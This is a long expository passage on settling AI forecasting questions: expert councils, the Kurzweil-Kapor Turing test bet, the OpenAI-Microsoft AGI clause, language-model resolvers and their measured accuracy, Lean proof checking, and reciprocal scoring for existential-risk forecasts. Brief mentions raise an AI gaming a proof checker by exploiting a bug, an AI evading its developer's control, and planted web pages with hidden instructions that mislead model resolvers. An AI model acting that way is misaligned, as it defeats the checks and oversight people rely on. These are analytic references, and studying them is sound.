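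Similarity questions arise when a benchmark disappears or changes. If researchers switch to training their systems on the next version of a video game, a council could judge whether the new results match the old standard. Definition questions concern the meaning of phrases such as "hard-coded domain knowledge" or "without human help". Valuation questions call for an opinion, such as how plausible a research program seems.

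According to the recruitment form for the AI Resolution Council, as it was also called, the council would have at least five members with a technical background in AI, drawn from a range of organizations and fields. They would meet about once a quarter and decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Parallel would select the requests and prepare the reading material. Members would be publicly named and receive a symbolic payment. On a separate request form for the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, users were told to show forecasters the exact wording that the members would see. This is sensible because the forecasters and the council might otherwise answer different questions.

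Members did not have to justify their votes. This saved time, but it conflicted with the council's aim of collecting its verdicts in a public dictionary to guide later cases. For example, if the council ruled that a chemist who rejects half of a model's suggestions has helped the model, nobody could tell without the reasons whether a chemist who rejects a tenth of them has helped too. The form estimated that each batch of questions would take a member five to nine hours, so five members would spend 25 to 45 hours in total. Metaculus' administrators, by comparison, want to resolve a question in about 15 minutes.

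Valuation questions have another weakness. If five named people will judge how plausible a research program is, a forecaster may do best by studying those people rather than the program. The organizers knew this and wanted evaluators whose opinions would be harder to predict than the underlying facts.

The council began as a trial and does not appear to have become the shared service its founders had planned. Its request form was still online in November 2025, but the council has settled no well-known AI forecast. Some private bets still ask experts to judge untested abilities. In one, whose terms were published by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a mutually agreed panel has broad discretion to decide which tasks AI can do by the end of 2027. A task counts if it would be feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no company has tried it. Without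 these limits, the judges could keep arguing about what a sufficiently determined lab might achieve.

Metaculus appoints its councils for single questions and, according to its FAQ, reserves them for questions that could be among the most important 1% on the platform. The councils are meant to make an "Ambiguous" ruling less likely. Members must choose the outcome that best fits the question and its criteria, much like the "better answer" test for Novo Banco. Metaculus may replace a member who is unavailable. A one-person council lacks the advantages of a majority vote. The FAQ sets no general voting rule, doesn't forbid members to forecast and doesn't require published reasons, so a careful question writer would add all three rules to the criteria.

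### A bet on the Turing test

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a computer tries to convince judges in a text conversation that it is human. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) set the stakes at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

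The rules of the bet in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) create a committee of three. Each bettor takes a seat or names someone to fill it, and these two members choose a third person with a "middle ground" position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which runs the bet, chooses the third member. If a bettor is unavailable, the foundation fills his seat with someone who shares his views.

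The committee writes the detailed procedure and picks three judges and three human contestants, whom the judges must not know. The judges' answers then settle the bet by a formula, so the committee doesn't vote on who wins. If it did, and the two partisans always voted against each other, the third member would decide every dispute alone. If that member were right 80% of the time, the committee would be too, compared with 90% for three independent judges who were each right 80% of the time.

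In each trial, every judge chats with the computer and the three people for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say it is human.
- The judges also rank the four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Even a perfect imitation of a person could fail the second condition through bad luck, because each judge has to rank somebody last.

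The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't state how many the computer has to pass. If it has a 30% chance of passing each trial, it would pass at least one of three 66% of the time, a majority 22% of the time and all three 3% of the time. If the committee doesn't set the required number before the first interview, its later choice could decide the bet.

Another outdated clause defines a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and gives the use of an external computer as an example of enhancement. Read strictly, it would disqualify nearly everyone who could serve as a judge or contestant in 2029. If the two bettors aren't available to agree on a change, the committee can change a rule that proves unfair or impossible to carry out, so this mistake need not ruin the bet.

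Kurzweil has already passed up one chance to claim victory. In 2014 the organizers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking and published a transcript of a conversation with it. Turning down a doubtful win makes a bettor a more credible committee member, though accepting such a weak program would also have embarrassed Kurzweil.

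Nobody has announced a settlement of the bet. On October 30, 2025, the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) showed an 85% chance, based on 525 forecasters, that a computer would pass under these rules. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes continuing disagreement about whether language models have passed the Turing test. People who disagree often have different tests in mind, a problem the bet avoids by specifying one. But whoever calls for an early session must pay for it, so a formal answer may not come until the final session in 2029.

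### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to have a panel rule on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their partnership began in 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, for years, the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

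OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" and "economically valuable" are very open to dispute, and OpenAI had the power to declare that its own systems met the definition, which could have freed it from its largest investor.

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a narrower test. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

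Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but the reported test concerned the ability to generate $100 billion, so somebody might still have had to judge a forecast of future earnings. It was also a poor test of AGI, because a company could earn that much from an advertising system that was useless at everything else, and a general system might earn little if rivals offered the same thing cheaply. The test protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not use the clause until its systems could at least earn the investors' full share.

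On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A favorable ruling would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, although payments already due would have been spread over a longer time. It would also have ended Microsoft's right to see OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products, including models built after AGI, would continue until 2032 either way.

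OpenAI would have gained from a Yes ruling, while Microsoft would have lost income and access. But Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have recovered part of that loss through the value of its shares.

The panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made, which protected Microsoft against a false claim of AGI. If OpenAI built AGI and found it convenient not to declare it, the panel had no announced power to act, so it offered nobody a remedy. The absence of a panel verdict therefore could not show whether AGI existed.

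OpenAI and Microsoft never published who would appoint the panel, how many members it would have or what majority it would need. They didn't publish the test it would apply either, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the members would rule on the charter's definition, the $100 billion figure or something else. The companies also never disclosed what evidence the panel could demand, when members would have to recuse themselves, whether the panel would give reasons or whether the losing side could appeal. As far as outsiders could tell, an "independent" panel could have consisted of retired judges or of consultants whom both companies already paid. Traders with $432 million of swaps on Novo Banco knew far more about how their dispute would be decided.

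On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same", but they still didn't publish either one. On April 27, they announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its license to models and products through 2032, but the license would no longer be exclusive.

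Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The announcement did not mention abolishing the panel, but the payments and the license now had fixed dates, which left the panel little to decide. Neither company had announced any members in the six months the panel had existed on paper.

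## Language models and proof checkers as resolvers

The AI Resolution Council expected each member to spend five to nine hours on a batch of questions. A program can answer a question in minutes for very little money. It has no bet on the outcome, though its developer may care about the result. Both language models and proof checkers can do a resolver's work. A language model weighs news reports and other evidence, as a human resolver would, and can misread them. A proof checker can only confirm that a mathematical proof is valid, but it does so with near certainty.

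### How a language-model resolver works

Suppose a program has to resolve the antibiotic question. It searches the web and collects pages, leaving out any published long after the deadline. A language model receives those pages along with the question and its criteria, and returns Yes or No, a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasons. Several models can answer separately and vote. If they disagree or report low confidence, the program passes the question to a person.

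FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems, published the instructions for its language model resolver in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026). The model has to follow the criteria literally and write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question. It also has to list its searches verbatim and identify the weakest steps in its reasoning. These requirements make a ruling easier to audit than a vote by token holders, who don't have to explain their decisions.

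A well-written explanation can also mislead a human reviewer. Tarun Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

### Accuracy on easy and doubtful questions

Kota tested GPT-5 Nano (which parts of the thesis call GPT-4o), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 on 1,189 Kalshi questions that closed in May 2025 or later, after the models' training data ended. All three models read the same pages, at most ten per question, and Kota combined their votes, giving more weight to confident answers.

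Bosse and colleagues built a system that both writes and resolves questions. Starting from 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts, it produced 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker when they disagreed. A human forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen rulings.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, studied only Polymarket markets in which somebody had disputed a proposed outcome. Five models searched the web and answered each question three times, and the researchers took each model's most common answer as its final one.

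| Questions | Answer key | Number | Match with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, all | Kalshi's rulings | 1,189 | 83.4% |
| Kalshi, models unanimous and confident | Kalshi's rulings | 563 | 97.9% |
| Kalshi, models split two to one | Kalshi's rulings | 211 | 57.8% |
| Machine-written, random sample | One human forecaster | 100 | 96% |
| Polymarket, disputed (best of five models) | Polymarket's final outcomes | 259 | 89.6% |

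On the Kalshi questions, a resolver that always answered No would have been right 59% of the time, and the models clearly did better than that. But when they disagreed, the majority answer was right only slightly more than half the time. A platform could let the models settle the 563 questions on which they were unanimous and confident, and send the other 626 to its staff. That would cut the staff's work by almost half, but the platform would still pay the wrong side on 12 questions, with no sign of the error.

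Accuracy was among the lowest in the categories closest to AI forecasting. The combined vote was right on 58% of the 50 questions about companies and 60% of the 10 about science and technology, compared with 93% of sports questions. These samples are small, but the figure for companies is low enough to be a concern.

The 96% for machine-written questions is impressive, but FutureSearch's system had already thrown out questions that looked ambiguous or hard for a machine to resolve. The copies of Gemini disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 that remained, or about 9%. A random sample of 100 would contain only about nine of those disputed questions, too few to show how well the system handles doubtful cases.

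A disputed question isn't always a hard one, so the disputed Polymarket markets don't necessarily contradict Kota's poor result on doubtful questions. More than half of UMA's votes found only that somebody had proposed an outcome too early. Wen and colleagues describe a typical market in which somebody proposed an outcome again after the dispute and the market then resolved. If nobody disputed that second proposal, the market settled without a binding vote, probably because the answer had become obvious.

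On the disputed markets, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each matched the final outcome 88–90% of the time, compared with 71% for a version of GPT-4o designed for web search.

### What each study took as the correct answer

Wen and colleagues measured agreement with Polymarket's final outcomes, but agreement doesn't show that a model was correct. A model that said Ukraine had agreed to the minerals deal by the end of March 2025 would have matched that market's outcome and still been wrong. If 5% of the final outcomes in the sample were false, a model that agreed with 89.6% of all outcomes could have been right anywhere from 84.6% of the time, if it repeated every false outcome, to 94.6%, if it repeated none.

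The models may also have seen the answers. The researchers told them to use only information from before the final decision, but relied on the prompt to enforce this. A model that came across a report of the outcome could have copied it.

Kalshi's rulings are a better answer key for simple questions, though Kalshi has also made mistakes, as with the 49ers. Of the three, only the human check by Bosse and colleagues compared the program with someone who had researched the questions independently of any platform. FutureSearch hired the forecaster, who spent an average of 13 minutes on each question. A second checker would have shown how often careful people disagree.

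Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules alone. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Platforms therefore can't yet count on a model to flag badly worded questions before trading opens. The task is hard partly because many disputes are caused by premature proposals, which can't be predicted from the wording.

### Mistakes that several models share

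A simple majority vote of Kota's three models was right 82.9% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 82.4%. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time. Extra votes add little when models make the same mistakes, and Llama was wrong in 77% of the cases where DeepSeek was wrong.

One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. The retrieved pages indicated cuts of about $825 billion, and all three models identified this, but they answered No because no page stated that the bill had become law. Kalshi had resolved the question as Yes. For another question, about the level of the S&P 500 stock index, the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models again answered that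 the index had not reached the level, when they should have answered that the evidence was insufficient.

FutureSearch's resolver made similar mistakes. Asked whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, the Gemini agents found no report of it and wrongly took that as proof it hadn't happened. A person would have searched the Treasury's database, but many AI agents have trouble with search forms and pages that load only after a click.

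A bias towards No would be a particular problem for questions about AI. A lab may publish a test result on page 140 of a technical report that no newspaper covers, and a resolver that relies on search results would miss it. If the question was whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, a mistaken No would make the model look safer than it is.

Letting the models answer "not enough evidence" would help. Kota's models had to choose Yes or No. FutureSearch's resolver could annul a question, but it annulled only one of the three in the human sample that it should have. All five of its annulments in the full set came from Claude, and Gemini alone would have made none. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's habit of trusting search snippets, but the published prompt may also contribute, because it requires a ruling of true or false and mentions annulment only in its instructions for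 explaining that ruling.

Debate between the models didn't help either. When Kota let them read each other's arguments and answer again, accuracy was only 76%, compared with 81–82% in the test without debate. Something other than the debate must have caused the drop, because accuracy was already about 75–76% before the debate began. The models then changed 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two out of 3,567. These results don't support Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers.

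### Who has a stake in the model's answer

Suppose the lab that announced the antibiotic also makes the model that resolves the question. The lab wants a Yes and can change the model before the ruling. Even without cheating, a model trained partly on the lab's own writing might interpret the lab's announcements charitably. None of the three studies tested for this kind of bias. Using a rival's model might not solve the problem, because the rival would prefer a No.

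The question's writer could instead name a fixed version of a model that anyone can download. Traders could then repeat the ruling themselves, and no company could alter the model in the meantime. But traders could also run the model in advance to find out what kind of page would change its answer.

A model can also benefit from its own rulings. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions and also ranked first as a forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 compared with 0.149 for GPT-5 (lower is better). If Gemini misinterpreted a question the same way when forecasting and resolving it, its mistaken forecast would get a good score. Suppose 2% of the rulings were false, and in each case Gemini had given the false answer 80% and GPT-5 had given it 60%. Correcting those rulings would raise Gemini's score by 0.012 and GPT-5's by 0.004, reducing Gemini's lead by about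 half. The real effect is probably smaller, since no evidence shows that the mistakes consistently favored Gemini.

Outsiders can influence a model by planting web pages. Kota's models all read the same pages, so one convincing fake could fool all three, and their unanimous answer would go through without human review. If it fooled only two, the split vote would alert a person. Kota suggests testing this but has not done so. Publishing a fake news story costs far less than buying 65% of the votes at UMA. A page can also contain hidden instructions to the model, which a human reader would ignore.

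UMA already runs a language-model resolver, the Optimistic Truth Bot, which costs about half a cent per question. One part sends each question either to software that looks up data or to a model that searches the web. Another part compares the result with the market's current Polymarket price. The bot can answer "Too Early", which should prevent the most common mistake in UMA's disputes. Kota gives the bot's accuracy as about 90% in one place and 78% in another.

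The price check is useful when the facts are clear, because a false answer will usually trade at a very low price. It is less useful when the wording is in dispute, because the price then reflects how traders expect the token holders to vote. People still make the final decisions on the main platforms. Token holders vote on disputes at Polymarket, and staff decide at Kalshi and Metaculus.

### What a proof checker settles

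Mathematics allows a much stricter check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote it or what they stand to gain.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function ζ, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states it for every complex number s:

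if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. No paper came with it, so mathematicians couldn't review it in the usual way (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities announced their "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

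Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Others put the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) documents an outside check by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, which confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The check matters because someone could add the hypothesis itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

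Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic, whose own result was under review. Separate checking programs gave the verdicts. If Claude had judged the proof, that would have been a serious conflict of interest. Sutherland published the files and commands needed to repeat the checks, and the fastest checker took less than four minutes on a powerful computer.

Checkers can have bugs, and AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that some people worried an AI would exploit a bug in Lean instead of producing a real proof, though Breitner had never seen an AI attempt this without being asked. Breitner had just built a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Both con-leche and the older checkers accepted Alpöge's proof. Their agreement is much stronger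 evidence than agreement between language models, because a false proof would have to get past several programs with different code, including one proved sound.

### Whether the statement matches the question

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's blog post, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The two-line version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

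This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but easier to prove than the original is dangerous. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main result, according to Xena. One paper proved a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covered only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but someone who read only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

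The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case because its formal statement is short and experts had examined the definitions behind it. The statement had also appeared in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before the proof, so Alpöge couldn't have adjusted the wording to suit the result. Other theorems are much harder to state. When the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions needed for the statement alone ran to about 5,600 lines. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully.

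### Whether the proof counts as the AI's

The Lean code doesn't show who had the ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an announcement in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simpler problem and guiding the work to the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By this account, a question about whether an AI would prove the hypothesis "without human help" should resolve No, and one about whether a proof would be found with substantial help from AI should resolve Yes.

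A question about whether the AI did most of the work would be much harder to settle. The best evidence would be the records of Alpöge's work with Claude. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits if Claude is thought to have done more, although a mathematician also has a personal reason to claim credit. A proof checker can't determine who contributed what, so a resolver would have to judge that as they would judge the chemists' part in the antibiotic.

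### What counts as settled

Mowshowitz reports that Metaculus forecasters expected the hypothesis to be settled in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. The right resolution date for such a question depends on whether a machine-checked proof is enough or mathematicians must also accept it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, requires more than a machine check. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute says that mathematicians must also understand the proof and that it must gain broad acceptance. That is reasonable for a prize meant to advance mathematics, but a market that named the prize as its resolution source would still be unresolved in December 2026, even though the theorem was proved in November. The Olympiad markets similarly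 depended on awards that the winning models couldn't receive.

Kalshi already has a market on P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. After the Riemann proof, the price of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks this was an overreaction and that the market's 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days is also too high. A Lean check might take a day, while broad acceptance could take years, so traders need to know which counts as verification. The writer of a future question could make this clear by naming the exact formal statement and the checkers that must accept its proof.

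## Forecasts whose outcome cannot be checked in time

A forecast that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 could stay unresolved until then, when many of the people making such forecasts will be dead. If the forecast is about human extinction, nobody would be left to resolve it Yes. Only survival could ever be scored, so a forecaster who said 0% would beat one who honestly said 3%.

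Bets on extinction fail for the same reason, since no buyer of Yes could collect. A buyer of No could, but would have to wait. At 4% interest, $1 paid at the end of 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents today, so even a trader who is certain of survival has no reason to pay 90 cents for it. A market could pay interest on contracts while traders wait, which would help buyers of No but not buyers of Yes. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) examines this idea with ten traders simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The traders can also put their money elsewhere, and in pilot runs those with a low tolerance for risk mostly did.

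Other important forecasts are counterfactual, such as whether a new law would reduce the risk from AI. If the law passes, nobody can observe the world without it. An expert panel could give a verdict, but it would have no outcome to check the verdict against.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts. The organizer recruits people with strong records and divides them into two teams that don't communicate. Each person's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

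Suppose the five members of team B put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 20%. Their median is 4%. A member of team A who said 5% gets a penalty of (5 − 4)² = 1, and one who said 12% gets a penalty of (12 − 4)² = 64.

In the paper's model, forecasters care about the truth (with weight α) and about the prize (with weight π). The best report is then

f = (α × own estimate + π × expected median) / (α + π)

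Honesty is an equilibrium when forecasters expect the other team's median to equal their own estimate, because each should then report that estimate. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10%, expects a median of 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth should report (10 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 4%.

When forecasters are rewarded for agreeing, honesty is only one possible equilibrium. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each answer is stable if all three give it. The lazy answers stop being stable if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does the work, everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number, and the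 prize is worth the effort.

### Two experiments

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that resolved. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and COVID-19 cases in India. They told one group that it would be scored against the outcomes, a second that it would be scored on how close its forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that it would not be scored. Seventeen superforecasters also took part. The errors below are standardized, and lower is better.

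| Group | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat no scoring. It matched ordinary scoring on people's best guesses but did slightly worse on the full range of their forecasts (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that the method makes people try. However, participants had good reason to expect superforecasters to be roughly right about next month's oil price, and there is much less reason to expect that about AI catastrophe.

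In the second experiment, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how many American lives each of 13 pandemic policies would save. The teams' estimates for that year had a rank correlation of 0.83, which the researchers took as a sign that the method gives stable results. But the teams read many of the same epidemiological models, so they could have agreed without being right. Their pooled median forecast for US Covid deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was almost 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, but the toll had exceeded that by more than 200,000 before October.

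In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs. They estimated the average difference at 15%, so most of the distortion was probably small.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to a post by the institute and Rose Hadshar, the method applied to questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. This removes some of the pressure to skew one's own forecast, but the prize rewarded only the predictions about other people.

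The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, top fifth by reciprocal score | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts, top fifth by reciprocal score | 3% | 0.24% |

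People who were better at predicting others' forecasts thus tended to see less danger. If they are also more accurate about the distant future, their lower estimates deserve more weight. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may just know each other's opinions.

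*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed its views much after four months of discussion, and that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. That error doesn't show that their forecasts about AI were wrong.

### Markets that supply their own outcome

A self-resolving market replaces the missing outcome with its own last forecast. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and give a probability. After each report, the market ends with a small probability. The last few forecasters (k of them) receive a flat fee. Everyone else gets

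r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where p is the report before theirs, q is their own and r is the final one. Suppose the market stands at 10%, a forecaster moves it to 20%, and it eventually ends at 30%. The formula gives 0.1255, or $12.55 if one unit is worth $100. If the market ends at 5% instead, the forecaster loses $7.72.

Without the flat fee, a forecaster could profit by misleading the next one. In the paper's example, a forecaster has evidence that supports a probability of 49% but could pretend it supports 99%. If the next forecaster knows almost nothing, they will believe the report and repeat it, and the liar will earn far more than an honest forecaster would. Lying stops being profitable when enough people with independent evidence report before the market ends. The market also ends at random, so nobody knows in advance whose report will be final.

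Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium if everyone is rational, starts from the same prior beliefs and has evidence that is independent of everyone else's given the true answer. They also give a formula for how many later forecasters are enough. If each forecaster has a clue that points to the right answer 80% of the time, 21 later forecasters are enough to guarantee that an honest forecaster's belief is within one percentage point of the final report they can expect. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the number rises to 149. Evidence about AI catastrophe is probably closer to the second case, and it would be hard to find 149 people whose evidence doesn't come from the same few papers and essays.

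Nobody in the paper traded in such a market, and the authors call experiments the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which researchers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the traders had thought that the actual results would determine their payouts, so its accuracy doesn't show that a market works when traders know it will settle on its own prices. The same review warns that an ordinary market that settles this way is a bubble, with nothing to anchor the price.

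### When everyone makes the same mistake

Both methods pay people for agreeing with others, just as token holders are paid for voting with the majority. Suppose a self-resolving market on AI catastrophe stands at 5%, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 40% expects the market to end at 6%. At $100 per unit of score, the forecaster would expect to lose about $31 by reporting 40% and to earn 10 cents by reporting 6%.

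Srinivasan and colleagues answer that this forecaster should expect later ones to learn from the 40% report, so the final forecast would on average match it. That follows if everyone shares the same prior beliefs. Otherwise, later forecasters may dismiss the report as the work of a crank. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, conclude that these markets need a common prior to be truthful, and the tournament's two camps didn't have one. Srinivasan and colleagues have a better answer to outright copying, which is that if everyone repeats the same number, everyone after the first earns nothing from the scoring formula because they haven't improved on the previous report.

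Karger and colleagues rely on choosing good forecasters, because a team is unlikely to win by expecting bias from another team with a strong record. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, the natural answer for teams to agree on if each expects the others to aim for accuracy.

They also address the worry that a forecaster might hide evidence the other team lacks. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, that rises to 61%. An opponent who finds the evidence must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

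The record on AI weakens the case for trusting a panel of superforecasters. In the tournament, they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The tournament scored that question against the actual outcome. Had it used reciprocal scoring against the superforecasters instead, someone who believed 20% would have done best to report about 2%, and no later event would have corrected the score.

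### Attempts to add outside evidence

Some newer designs try to base the result on more than opinion. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market where traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, and which can settle on that evidence once it has a set number of pieces. In the main example, traders bet on which language model is better at some task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. The market then draws a winner at random, with better odds for the model that answered more questions correctly. With one possible setting, a model that got 60% right would beat one that got 50% right only 73% of the time. A stricter setting would make the better model win more often, but would also give each submitted question more influence over the payout. The design suits questions that people can break into many small tests, and forecasts about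 the end of the world are hard to break up this way.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, the family of methods to which reciprocal scoring belongs, to evaluate language models without trusted answers. A model earns points if its answer helps a second model predict a third model's answer. If seeing the first answer doubles the probability that the second model assigns to the third's answer, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. Informative answers should score well, but so should a mistake that several models share, and language-model resolvers have often made the same mistakes.

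*Save 2050* (2026) proposes a platform for very long-term predictions that would score forecasters repeatedly before their predictions resolve, much as futures exchanges settle gains and losses every day. The interim scores would be based partly on the consensus of later forecasters and partly on indicators that can be checked sooner.

### Indicators that resolve sooner

An indicator is useful if its answer would change people's forecasts on the long-run question. Organizers can look for one by asking experts who disagree what they would need to see by 2030 to revise their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster puts AI catastrophe at 2% and thinks there is a 25% chance that an AI will evade its developer's control before 2030. They would raise their forecast to 5% if that happened and lower it to 1% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. If both answers would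 leave the forecast at 2%, the indicator would be worthless for this purpose, however easy it was to resolve. Good indicators are hard to find, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, call proxies for such distant outcomes "elusive".

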